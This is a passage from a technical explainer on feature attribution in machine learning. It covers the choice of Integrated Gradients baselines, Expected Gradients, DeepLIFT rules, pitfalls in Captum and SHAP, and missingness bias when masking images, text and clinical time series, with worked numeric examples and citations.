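Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a network that recognises objects in photographs. The method did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. They also describe a model that predicts medical risk from blood sugar and other inputs. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes none of the patient's high risk to it.

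To see how credit moves between pixels, suppose a model counts the black pixels in a 100-pixel picture of a stain, with black as 0 and white as 1. Its output is the sum of 1 − x over all pixels, where x is a pixel's value. The picture has 20 black pixels.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Each black pixel | Each white pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 100 | 0 | −1 | −80 |
| All white | 0 | +1 | 0 | +20 |
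| The opposite colour at every pixel | 80 | +1 | −1 | −60 |
| Random greys, averaged | 50 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −30 |
| Pictures that are 20% black at every pixel, averaged | 20 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

With a black baseline, a model that detects black pixels appears to respond only to white ones. The attributions are correct relative to a completely black image, but few people looking at a dark stain would make that comparison.

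### The usual baselines and their drawbacks

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements for the black image but did not name a best one. The table also includes two choices from other work, the average value and the opposite class.

| Baseline | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Zeros or a single colour | Features with that value get no credit |
| The average value of each feature | A person with an average income gets no credit for income |
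| The farthest possible value of each pixel | The baseline resembles a photographic negative, so it still contains most of the information in the image |
| A blurred copy of the image | Smooth areas barely change, so edges and fine texture get most of the credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the noise by chance, and noise ignores the similarity between neighbouring pixels |
| An example from the opposite class | The user must choose the class, and features common to both classes get little credit |
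| Many training examples, averaged | The calculation needs more samples, and the user must choose the examples |

The last choice is called Expected Gradients. It draws baselines from the training data, calculates Integrated Gradients for each and averages the results. To save time, the usual version picks one random point on the path for each baseline instead of following the whole path:

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ), over random baselines x′ and random α between 0 and 1.

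The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines, apart from sampling error. In the credit model, the four kinds of borrower can serve as baselines for the input (2, 2, 2).

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 3/8 | 3/8 | −1/4 |

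With the same four rows and marginal replacement, SHAP gives attributions of 7/24, 7/24 and −1/12. Both methods' attributions add up to 1/2, but the protective factor's is three times as large with Expected Gradients. Averaging over data reduces the zero-credit problem but doesn't make the two methods agree. It also doesn't prevent unrealistic inputs, since a point halfway between two photographs is a blend of both images.

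Opposite-class baselines suit questions about what separates two diagnoses. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains a model that finds tumours in microscope slides. An earlier network turns small patches of each slide into lists of numbers, which the model takes as input. Vu and colleagues argue that, as a baseline, a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the model, the average patch leans towards the more common class, and a randomly chosen patch may come from the same class as the slide. They therefore compare tumour slides with patches from tumour-free ones.

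Their method also replaces the model's output with the squared distance between its logits for the slide and for the baseline. The attributions add up to that squared distance, so they are not shares of the tumour score, and a fall in the score counts the same as an equal rise. Their test begins with patches from the opposite class, which may favour a baseline of the same kind.

Choosing the baseline that gives the most convincing attribution map is risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after encoding each digit's label in the brightness of the image's top left corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a map that traced the digit neatly. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, which the network relied on.

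### How much the baseline changes the results

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, attribute such disagreement mainly to baselines. In one of their examples, a feature with an average of 2 adds its value to the outcome. Its average attribution is about 2 with a zero baseline and about 0 with a mean baseline, so the choice of baseline can make the feature look important or irrelevant.

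They then trained networks on simulated data with 12 features and known effects, repeating each setting 200 times, and checked whether each feature's attributions rose and fell with its true effect. Zero baselines did worse when the features were not centred on zero, especially if the effects were nonlinear. Using the mean as the baseline largely fixed this. Subtracting the mean from each feature before training also fixed it, because zero and the mean then coincide. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so they don't show how baselines behave in those cases, where attribution is hardest.

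Newer measurements on images also show large differences. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three baselines on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives scores for standard Integrated Gradients and two variants that follow other paths.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
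|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion test restores pixels to an image in order of attribution and tracks the model's confidence in its prediction. The deletion test removes them in the same order. DiffID is high when the top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the prediction and removing them sharply lowers the model's confidence. In the main experiment, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159.

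DiffID uses only the ranking of the pixels. It doesn't measure whether the attributions have the right sizes or whether the baseline suits the user's question. By this measure, replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image almost doubled the ordinary method's score, but no baseline was best for all three methods.

Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. The spectral method separates the difference between the image and the baseline into layers, from broad shapes to fine detail, and adds them in that order. The spectral method's advantage over the straight-line path is 0.189 with a zero baseline but only 0.010 with a blurred one, so a better baseline removes much of the new path's benefit.

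The spectral method also has a setting for how much the layers overlap as it adds them. Complete overlap gives ordinary Integrated Gradients. For one network and a set of pet photographs, raising the overlap from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the score from 0.521 to 0.363. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered the score by an average of 0.129 over nine combinations of network and dataset. The worst baseline lowered the ordinary method's score by only slightly more.

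### Methods that try to avoid the choice

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction. For a network with 1,000 classes, the baseline prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1%, which represents having no information. The algorithm starts from the explained image and changes its pixels in small steps until the network's prediction is close to the baseline prediction, collecting gradients along the way. The user doesn't choose a baseline image because the algorithm produces one.

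In the two-class credit model, the uninformative prediction is a 50% chance of default, or a logit of 0. Many borrowers have that prediction, so the method's steps determine which one becomes the baseline. A simplified version, with no smoothing and very small steps, changes each feature in proportion to its gradient. It moves from the borrower at (2, 2, 2) to a baseline of (5/3, 5/3, 7/3), and each of the three features gets 10/3 points of the 10-point change in the logit. The protective factor now counts towards default because the borrower's value is lower than the baseline value.

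The endpoint also depends on units. If the lender records x₁ in units ten times smaller, its values are ten times as large and its weight falls from 10 to 1. The same calculation then gives x₁ only 0.05 of the 10 points, although every borrower's predicted risk is unchanged. With a fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions in either unit.

Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the path depends on how the input is represented, and call the reference prediction an explicit design choice. A lender, for example, might use the average default rate as the reference instead of 50%. The algorithm may stop short of its target, and the attributions then add up to the change from the endpoint it reached. On five of six networks, FRInGe beat all ten other methods on a test that restores pixels and compares the sizes of their attributions with changes in confidence. It was not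 the best at ranking pixels. The results were most sensitive to two new settings that the user has to choose, the limit on step length and the amount of smoothing.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the path and baseline but change how credit is divided. At each step, every pixel gets a share of the change in output that depends on its squared gradient gᵢ²:

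share of pixel i = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

The formula has no factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel can get credit with a black baseline. But a feature the model ignores also gets credit, because exp(0) is 1. For f = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the default τ = 3 gives x₁ 0.58 and the unused x₂ 0.42. A smaller τ reduces the error, and x₂ gets almost nothing at τ = 0.1.

Small disturbances to the image changed the resulting maps about 47 times less, on average, than they changed the next-best method's maps, while pixel rankings were about as good. Some of that stability probably comes from spreading credit evenly, since a map that gave every pixel the same share would be almost perfectly stable.

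The baseline matters for this method too. Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines on two networks and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped the object in the picture. Plain-colour baselines gave similar results. A Gaussian noise baseline reduced the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 for one network but only from 0.162 to 0.158 for the other, so a test on one model doesn't show which baselines are safe for another.

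### A flag for missing values

Many datasets have gaps, and a common solution is to give the model two inputs for each measurement. One is the value x, and the other is a flag m, which is 1 if someone recorded the value and 0 if not. A simple model uses the value when it exists and a constant c otherwise:

f = m × x + (1 − m) × c.

Suppose c = 1 and a person has a recorded value of 4, so m = 1, x = 4 and f = 4. The baseline is a missing value stored as zero, so m = 0, x = 0 and f = 1. The attributions must add up to 4 − 1 = 3.

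At a fraction α of the way along the straight path, m = α and x = 4α. The gradient for x is m, or α, which averages 1/2 over the path. Multiplying by the distance of 4 gives x an attribution of 2. The gradient for the flag is x − c, or 4α − 1, which averages 1. The flag moves by 1, so its attribution is 1.

In real data, the flag is always 0 or 1, but at the midpoint the calculation uses the gradient at 0.5, as if the person's value were half recorded. The formula happens to be well behaved there, but a neural network trained only on flags of 0 and 1 may not be.

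The split also depends on the number stored in place of the missing value, which varies between databases. This model ignores that number when m = 0, so the baseline's output is always 1.

| Code for a missing value | Attribution of x | Attribution of m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −999 | 501.5 | −498.5 | 3 |

All four baselines represent the same situation. Changing the path also changes how the attribution is split. With a code of 0, switching the flag on first and then raising x attributes −1 to the flag and 4 to x. Raising x first attributes 3 to the flag and 0 to x, but this path includes a person whose x is 4 even though no value was recorded. The straight path gives the average of these two splits.

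Reversing the comparison can make Integrated Gradients credit a missing value. Suppose the person being explained has no recorded value, stored as m = 0 and x = 0, and the baseline is someone with a recorded value of 3. The output falls from 3 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives −1.5 to x and −0.5 to the flag, so the missing value gets most of the credit.

The safest number to report is the sum of the attributions for the value and its flag, because it doesn't depend on the code or the path. Another option is a baseline where the value is recorded and equal to the average. The flag then gets zero attribution for everyone whose value is recorded, and x's attribution reflects its difference from the average.

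### Padding masks, categories and words

Language models often process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones to equal length. A padding mask marks real words with 1 and padding with 0. Some models apply the mask by adding −10,000 × (1 − m) to a position's attention score, where m is the position's mask value and the score determines how much the model uses that position. If a user includes the mask in the Integrated Gradients path from baseline to input, a position with m = 0.99 still has a penalty of 100 and almost no influence. Nearly all the change in output occurs when m is above about 0.999. A calculation with 100 evenly spaced points would have at most one point in that range, so its attributions could miss most of the change.

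Users can avoid this by keeping the mask fixed and attributing only the words. The baseline then has the same length as the text being explained, so the attributions can't show whether length affected the prediction. Padding that appears in both gets zero attribution.

One-hot columns raise a different problem. Suppose a linear model adds 3 to the logit for renting, 1 for owning and 2 for other housing, and the applicant rents. A second model with 5 added to all three weights and 5 subtracted from the constant term produces the same logit as the first for every real applicant, because exactly one of the three columns is always 1.

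| Baseline for (rents, owns, other) | Rents | Owns | Other | Total for housing | Total in the equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| (0, 1, 0), an owner | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the average | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

An all-zero baseline describes someone with no housing status, and the total attribution across the housing columns then depends on an arbitrary constant in the model. If the baseline's columns add up to 1, the total no longer depends on that constant, but the individual columns' attributions still do. With an average baseline, the "owns" and "other" columns can also receive attribution for a renter's prediction. The total is therefore the better number to report here too.

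A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a list of zeros and adds up the attributions of a word's numbers to get the word's attribution. A point one tenth of the way from zero to the embedding of "bankrupt" is not the embedding of any word. Using other texts as baselines starts the path at real words, but compares words by position. If "the" is the third word in both texts, its attribution is zero, and adding one word at the start of either text would change the comparison for every word after it.

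### DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinear units

DeepLIFT uses no intermediate points between the baseline and the input, so its calculation never includes a value marked as partly recorded or an embedding partway between a word and its baseline. Its results depend on the rules for passing credit through each unit.

The Rescale rule's multiplier is Δy/Δu, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. If Δu is close to zero, the rule uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. For small changes, the ratio is close to the gradient, and Sarpong and Commey note that the rule then approaches Integrated Gradients.

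In a ReLU network without constant terms, every unit is zero at a zero baseline. For each ReLU unit, Δy/Δu then equals the gradient at the explained input, which is 1 if the unit's input is positive and 0 if it is negative. DeepLIFT therefore gives the same result as multiplying each feature by its gradient. Koenen and Wright use this equivalence to explain why the two methods sometimes agree. DeepLIFT has an advantage over the gradient only when the baseline is not zero or the network has constant terms or other kinds of unit.

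RevealCancel computes Shapley values for two bundles, the positive contributions to a unit, Δu⁺, and the negative ones, Δu⁻. If the unit computes g and its baseline input is u₀, the positive bundle gets

Δy⁺ = 1/2 × [g(u₀ + Δu⁺) − g(u₀)] + 1/2 × [g(u₀ + Δu⁺ + Δu⁻) − g(u₀ + Δu⁻)].

The first bracket adds the positive contributions before the negative ones, and the second adds them after. The negative bundle gets the rest of Δy, and each bundle's credit goes to its members in proportion to their contributions.

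The two ReLU networks introduced earlier show where the rules differ. Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1). In network A, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), moving from a baseline of zeros to this input raises the final unit's input from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The Rescale multiplier is therefore 1/2, which halves the features' contributions from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5.

Network B, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), subtracts the 1 earlier. The inner unit reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2, and the final unit has a multiplier of 1, so the attributions are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The subtraction therefore shrinks both attributions in network A but only the attribution to x₁ in network B.

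RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, but in other cases its attributions still depend on the network's structure. Suppose a network finds the largest of three numbers by computing the larger of a and b as a + ReLU(b − a), then comparing the result with c. When all three numbers rise from 0 to 1, RevealCancel assigns 1/4 to a, 1/4 to b and 1/2 to c. If the network compares b with c first, RevealCancel assigns 1/2 to a and 1/4 to each of the others.

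In Koenen and Wright's simulations, RevealCancel averaged over many baselines was the most reliable method, apart from plain gradients, for separating features that affected the outcome from those that didn't. Plain gradients were nearly perfect at this for linear effects and categories, but did worse than RevealCancel for nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data. Users of the two best-known software packages can't easily use RevealCancel, because SHAP's DeepExplainer and the DeepLift class in Captum, a PyTorch library, both use Rescale for ordinary nonlinear units.

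### Products, gates and attention

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums with fixed weights and functions of a single number, but not products of two changing values, which are common in modern networks. A recurrent network multiplies a stored value by a gate that controls how much of it is kept, and a transformer multiplies each word's information by an attention weight that depends on the other words. Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent networks as an open question.

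The missing-value model contains the product m × (x − c). If software has no rule for products and uses the ordinary gradient at the explained input, x gets 1 × 4 = 4 and the flag gets 3 × 1 = 3. These add to 7, although the output changes by only 3. The extra 4 is the product of the two changes, 1 × 4, which the calculation counts twice. Counting it once and splitting it equally between the factors gives 2 for x and 1 for the flag, the same as Integrated Gradients.

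SHAP's DeepExplainer has a rule of this kind for products in TensorFlow models. Its PyTorch version attaches rules to layers, so a multiplication written directly in the model's code gets none. Both versions work from lists of supported operations, which SHAP's release notes show growing one layer at a time. If the attributions fail SHAP's additivity check, DeepExplainer stops with an error that mentions an unsupported operation as a possible cause. Turning off the check removes the error but leaves the attributions wrong.

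Captum's DeepLift also attaches its rules only to certain types of layer, including ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling. A ReLU written as a plain function gives the same predictions as a ReLU layer, but Captum can't attach a rule to it. If network A uses plain functions, its attributions change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 3 and −1, which add up to 2 instead of 1. Using one layer object in two places can also break the calculation. Captum returns the gap between the actual and expected totals only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`, which is worth doing every time.

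Even when DeepExplainer runs without an error, its results may differ from those of other methods. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared explanations of a network that detects depression from the brain recordings of 140 people. Gradient-based methods and methods that alter the input largely identified the same recording sites as important, but DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer, gave a noticeably different pattern. DeepSHAP differs from Integrated Gradients in both its rules and its use of background data, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the disagreement.

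### Grouping features in Captum

Some of Captum's methods accept a `feature_mask`, which gives each input a group number. Inputs with the same number are then replaced together.

| Accept a feature mask | Don't accept one |
|---|---|
| Feature Ablation, Feature Permutation | Integrated Gradients |
| Shapley Values, Shapley Value Sampling | DeepLift, DeepLiftShap |
| KernelShap | GradientShap (a version of Expected Gradients) |
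| Lime | Saliency, Input × Gradient |

Another method, Occlusion, replaces everything inside a sliding rectangular window, so its groups have a fixed shape. The methods in the right-hand column calculate credit from gradients or DeepLIFT's multipliers instead of replacing features in turn, so the user must then add up the attributions of a group's features. For Integrated Gradients, that sum is also the group value.

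For the credit model, this code treats the two past-due measures as one feature:

```python
groups = torch.tensor([[0, 0, 1]])
credit = ShapleyValues(model).attribute(
    borrower, baselines=zeros, feature_mask=groups)
```

The result is 1, 1 and 0. Captum repeats the group's credit for every member, so adding up the output as usual counts the pair's credit of 1 twice.

### Shuffled DNA as a baseline

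In genomics, researchers have a substantive reason for their choice of baseline. Neural networks can predict from a DNA sequence, for example, whether a protein will bind to it. Binding often depends on a motif, a short pattern of the letters A, C, G and T. Researchers use DeepLIFT to find the motif, so they need a baseline that lacks it but otherwise resembles the sequence.

Shuffling the DNA sequence being explained provides a baseline. A common version preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, because some pairs are much rarer than others in real genomes. The baseline then has the same overall composition as the original sequence, but its motifs are usually broken up. Unlike a baseline of zeros, it is also a valid DNA sequence, with exactly one letter at each position.

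A single shuffle still has the zero-credit problem. If the four letters are equally common, about a quarter of the positions will keep their original letter by chance and get zero credit. Averaging over ten independent shuffles reduces the chance that a given position matches in all ten to about one in a million.

This baseline suits questions about the order of the letters, not about how common each letter is. If a network responds only to the share of G and C in the sequence, it produces the same output for every shuffle as for the original, and the attributions add up to zero. To test whether a network relies on composition, a researcher would have to compare the sequence with others that have a different mix of letters.

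## Masking images, text and time series, and tests that rely on masking

A shuffled DNA sequence is still a valid DNA sequence, but a photograph half covered with black squares is unlike anything most image models saw in training. The model may react to the squares themselves as well as to the loss of what they cover. *Missingness bias* is the shift in predictions caused by the masking itself rather than by the lost information. It distorts SHAP and LIME, which calculate attributions from masked inputs, and the tests researchers use to decide which attributions to trust.

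### A tumour that stays visible

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as showing a tumour. When they black out other parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The masks hid nothing relevant, so the black patches must have changed the prediction.

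A made-up model shows what this does to attributions. It divides a scan into 16 patches, one of which contains the tumour, and calculates

logit = −2 + 6t − 0.5k,

where t is 1 if a tumour is visible and 0 if not, and k is the number of black patches.

| Masked patches | Logit | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| The tumour patch | −2.5 | 8% |
| Eight other patches | 0 | 50% |
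| All 15 other patches | −3.5 | 3% |

Masking the tumour patch lowers the logit by 6.5. Six of those points reflect lost information, which a good model should react to, and the other 0.5 is missingness bias. With black as the replacement value, the Shapley values for the logit are 6.5 for the tumour patch and 0.5 for each of the others. The 15 irrelevant patches therefore get 7.5 points in total, more than the tumour patch.

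The tumour patch still ranks first here because every black patch has the same effect. But a patch with weak evidence against a tumour, worth −0.3, would get +0.2, which has the wrong sign. In a real network the effect of a black patch varies with its position and surroundings, so the ranking can change too.

### Measuring the bias

The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If p is a class's share of predictions on complete inputs and q is its share on masked ones, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

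Σ q × ln(q/p),

summed over the classes. Suppose a model calls half of all complete scans healthy, but 90% of masked ones. The measure is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A score of 0 means that the shares didn't change.

This measure doesn't separate bias from lost information as cleanly as the definition does. If the masks hide everything, a model does best by always predicting the most common class. With tumours in 60% of complete scans, a model that did this would score ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. The measure can also miss errors, because a model that mislabelled equal numbers of healthy and tumour scans would score 0. It is most informative when the masks leave the important evidence visible.

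### Photographs

Much of the early evidence comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which compared two image-recognition networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the researchers left out the tokens for masked patches, but for ResNet-50 they had to black the patches out.

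As the black area grew, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of a picture was black, ResNet-50's predictions were barely related to what remained visible. They changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

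Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under two different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. The transformer's explanations were guaranteed to agree perfectly because dropping a token involves no colour.

A second experiment gives better evidence. For each network, the researchers masked the patches ranked highest by four explanations: the network's own, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for the other type of network, and a random one. With ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a LIME explanation from a random one. With the transformer, its own explanation changed the predictions at the highest rate. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing largely fixed the problem.

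Training matters as well as the type of network. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 models that had been trained differently. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognised objects when average-coloured patches covered much of the image, but the standard one didn't. How strange a masked image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will handle it.

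How pixels are grouped also matters. For the same masked area, filling a few large segments with a plain colour disturbed the models less than filling many small ones. Fills that continued the surrounding picture worked better with small segments, where less content had to be invented.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) greatly reduce the bias by also applying the mask to a convolutional network's intermediate results, so that the network processes only the visible area. They also point out that a mask's shape can reveal the class. For example, cutting a bird out of a photograph along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole.

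### Words

There are several ways to remove a word from a text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five of them.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mask token | A special placeholder in place of the word |
| Attention mask | The word stays in the text, but the model can't use it |
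| Deletion | A shorter text |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's embedding |
| Averaged infilling | Words that a language model considers plausible, with the predictions averaged |

They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from two text collections and measured the loss of accuracy in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Mask tokens and attention masks did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than mask tokens, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masks. Averaged infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may be because a plausible word adds evidence of its own. For example, a language model could complete "the film was" with "wonderful" or "terrible".

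Padding isn't neutral either. It usually appears at one end of a text, with attention to it switched off. A padding token in the middle of a sentence is therefore an unfamiliar input if attention to it stays on. Switching that attention off amounts to using an attention mask.

Hase and colleagues argue that, accuracy aside, explanations that rely on unfamiliar inputs can mislead users. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's prediction for that token, which never appeared in the developer's training data. That prediction comes largely from the model's earlier training and random starting values, so a user who expects the explanation to reflect what the model learned about the task will misread it.

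Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each training text, with the same label. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts and nearly eliminated the differences between the four replacement methods they tested. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

### Clinical records and other time series

In a clinical record, zero is often a real value. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but a drug dose of zero is routine. If the hospital has rescaled each measurement to average zero, then zero describes an average patient.

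*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) and *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) test their methods on intensive-care records by replacing readings with zeros and, separately, with the patient's own average over time. The average avoids impossible values, but it can hide a blood pressure that has been dangerously low all day, because replacing those readings with their average changes almost nothing.

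Marking a value as missing has a different drawback. In a medical record, it makes it look as if the test was never done, and that can be informative in itself because doctors order tests for a reason. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) describes an experiment on intensive-care records in which more than 90% of the values for most measurements were missing. A model given only whether each value was present, not the value itself, predicted almost as well as one given everything.

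Some newer models read a record as a list of events, each with its own embedding. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that replacing an event's embedding with zeros gives credit to the existence of the observation. To find out whether a patient's high lactate mattered, rather than the fact that someone measured it, the event should be replaced with a lactate test that has an ordinary result.

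A generative model can supply more realistic values. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) draws replacements from a model that predicts a patient's next measurements from the earlier ones and any current ones that the mask keeps. *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (2024) fills gaps with a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for producing images, and averages the predictions over several fills. These methods measure the effect of departing from expected values. If a patient has been very ill but stable, the replacements will also indicate severe illness, so the latest readings may get little credit.

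### Correcting the output instead of the mask

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the model and the masks alone and correct the model's output. Their method, MCal, runs the model on complete inputs and records the predicted classes. It then masks features at random, records the new logits z, and fits a linear correction,

corrected logits = Wz + b,

so that the corrected output predicts the class the model chose for the complete input. With m classes, W and b contain m² + m numbers, or 20 for a model with four classes. The fitting problem has no false optima for the algorithm to get stuck in, and in the reported timing tests it took at most five seconds.

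When the masks hide the tumour, correcting the output cannot recover the lost information. MCal can at best estimate how often masked scans with similar logits showed a tumour before masking.

Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of masked features. In the made-up tumour model, a logit of −3 could come from a scan with a visible tumour and 14 black patches or from a healthy scan with two black patches, so a single correction would adjust both by the same amount. A correction that depends on the number of black patches can add back half a point for each one, which leaves the tumour patch with a credit of 6 and the other patches with 0.

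They tested MCal on eight medical datasets and compared it with several other remedies, including retraining on masked inputs. The last column shows the bias that remained after retraining, using the measure defined above.

| Datasets | Model | Replacement | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans; chest X-rays; breast tissue | ViT-B16, a vision transformer | Black patches | 0.0007; 0.027; 0.022 |
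| Two sets of medical exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model | The made-up word "UNKWORDS" | 0.170; 0.152 |
| Intensive care; breast cancer; fetal heart rate | XGBoost, a decision-tree model | The column's average | 0.0056; 0.0057; 0.0066 |

MCal often left less bias than retraining, though retraining left less on the brain scans. MCal also outperformed two standard methods of adjusting a model's confidence. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias on two of the three tables. MCal didn't reduce accuracy on complete inputs in the three datasets for which the paper plots it.

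The comparison with retraining was somewhat uneven because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while one retrained model handled all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

After calibration, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans better preserved the original prediction by themselves. Part of this improvement is expected because MCal is trained to recover the original prediction from a masked input. In another example, calibrating GPT-4o-mini gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about a drug's side effects. That makes medical sense, but it is one example, and Sridhar and colleagues say it needs expert validation.

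MCal needs the model's logits for many masked inputs, and some commercial services don't provide logits. It can overfit when there are many classes. The explanation describes the model and its correction together, so a hospital that uses the uncorrected model would be explaining a slightly different system from the one it uses.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
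| Training with masks | The developer can retrain the model, and later masks will resemble those in training | The explanation describes a new model while the old one stays in use |
| Generative infilling | A second model knows what belongs in the gap | The fill restores the masked evidence or adds new evidence |
| Dropping tokens | The model can read an incomplete input sensibly | The positions of the gaps may still carry information |
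| Calibrating outputs | The bias is a regular shift that a simple correction can undo | The output may no longer contain the information needed |

Blücher and colleagues unexpectedly found that, in a vision transformer, filling gaps with a diffusion model produced similar predictions and similar activity inside the network to dropping the tokens. Because the two methods work so differently, their agreement is some evidence that both come close to removing only the patch.

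Infilling can still fail badly when the model relies on the background. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a mask covers the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The prediction barely changes, so the snow appears not to matter. Conditional replacement has the same weakness in tables, because the remaining features can restore the information that the mask removed.

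Training with masks is the most thorough remedy if the developer does it before releasing the model, because the model being explained is then the same one people use. For a model already in use, dropping tokens or calibrating the output is more practical.

### Large language models

Most large language models learn to predict the next token of a text, so a mask token may have no learned meaning, and researchers use various substitutes. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the end-of-text token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention instead, because deleting a token moves every later one and may change how the software splits the text. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations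 insert a stand-in token to keep the length stable.

These choices are hard to defend as neutral. An end-of-text token in the middle of a prompt is a strong signal. The attribution-graph method won all 40 of its comparisons on two datasets using that replacement, but it might not win with another.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the removal method matters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest, by deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. An explanation's *win rate* is the share of random selections that it beats at preserving the original prediction, so a useless explanation should score about 50%.

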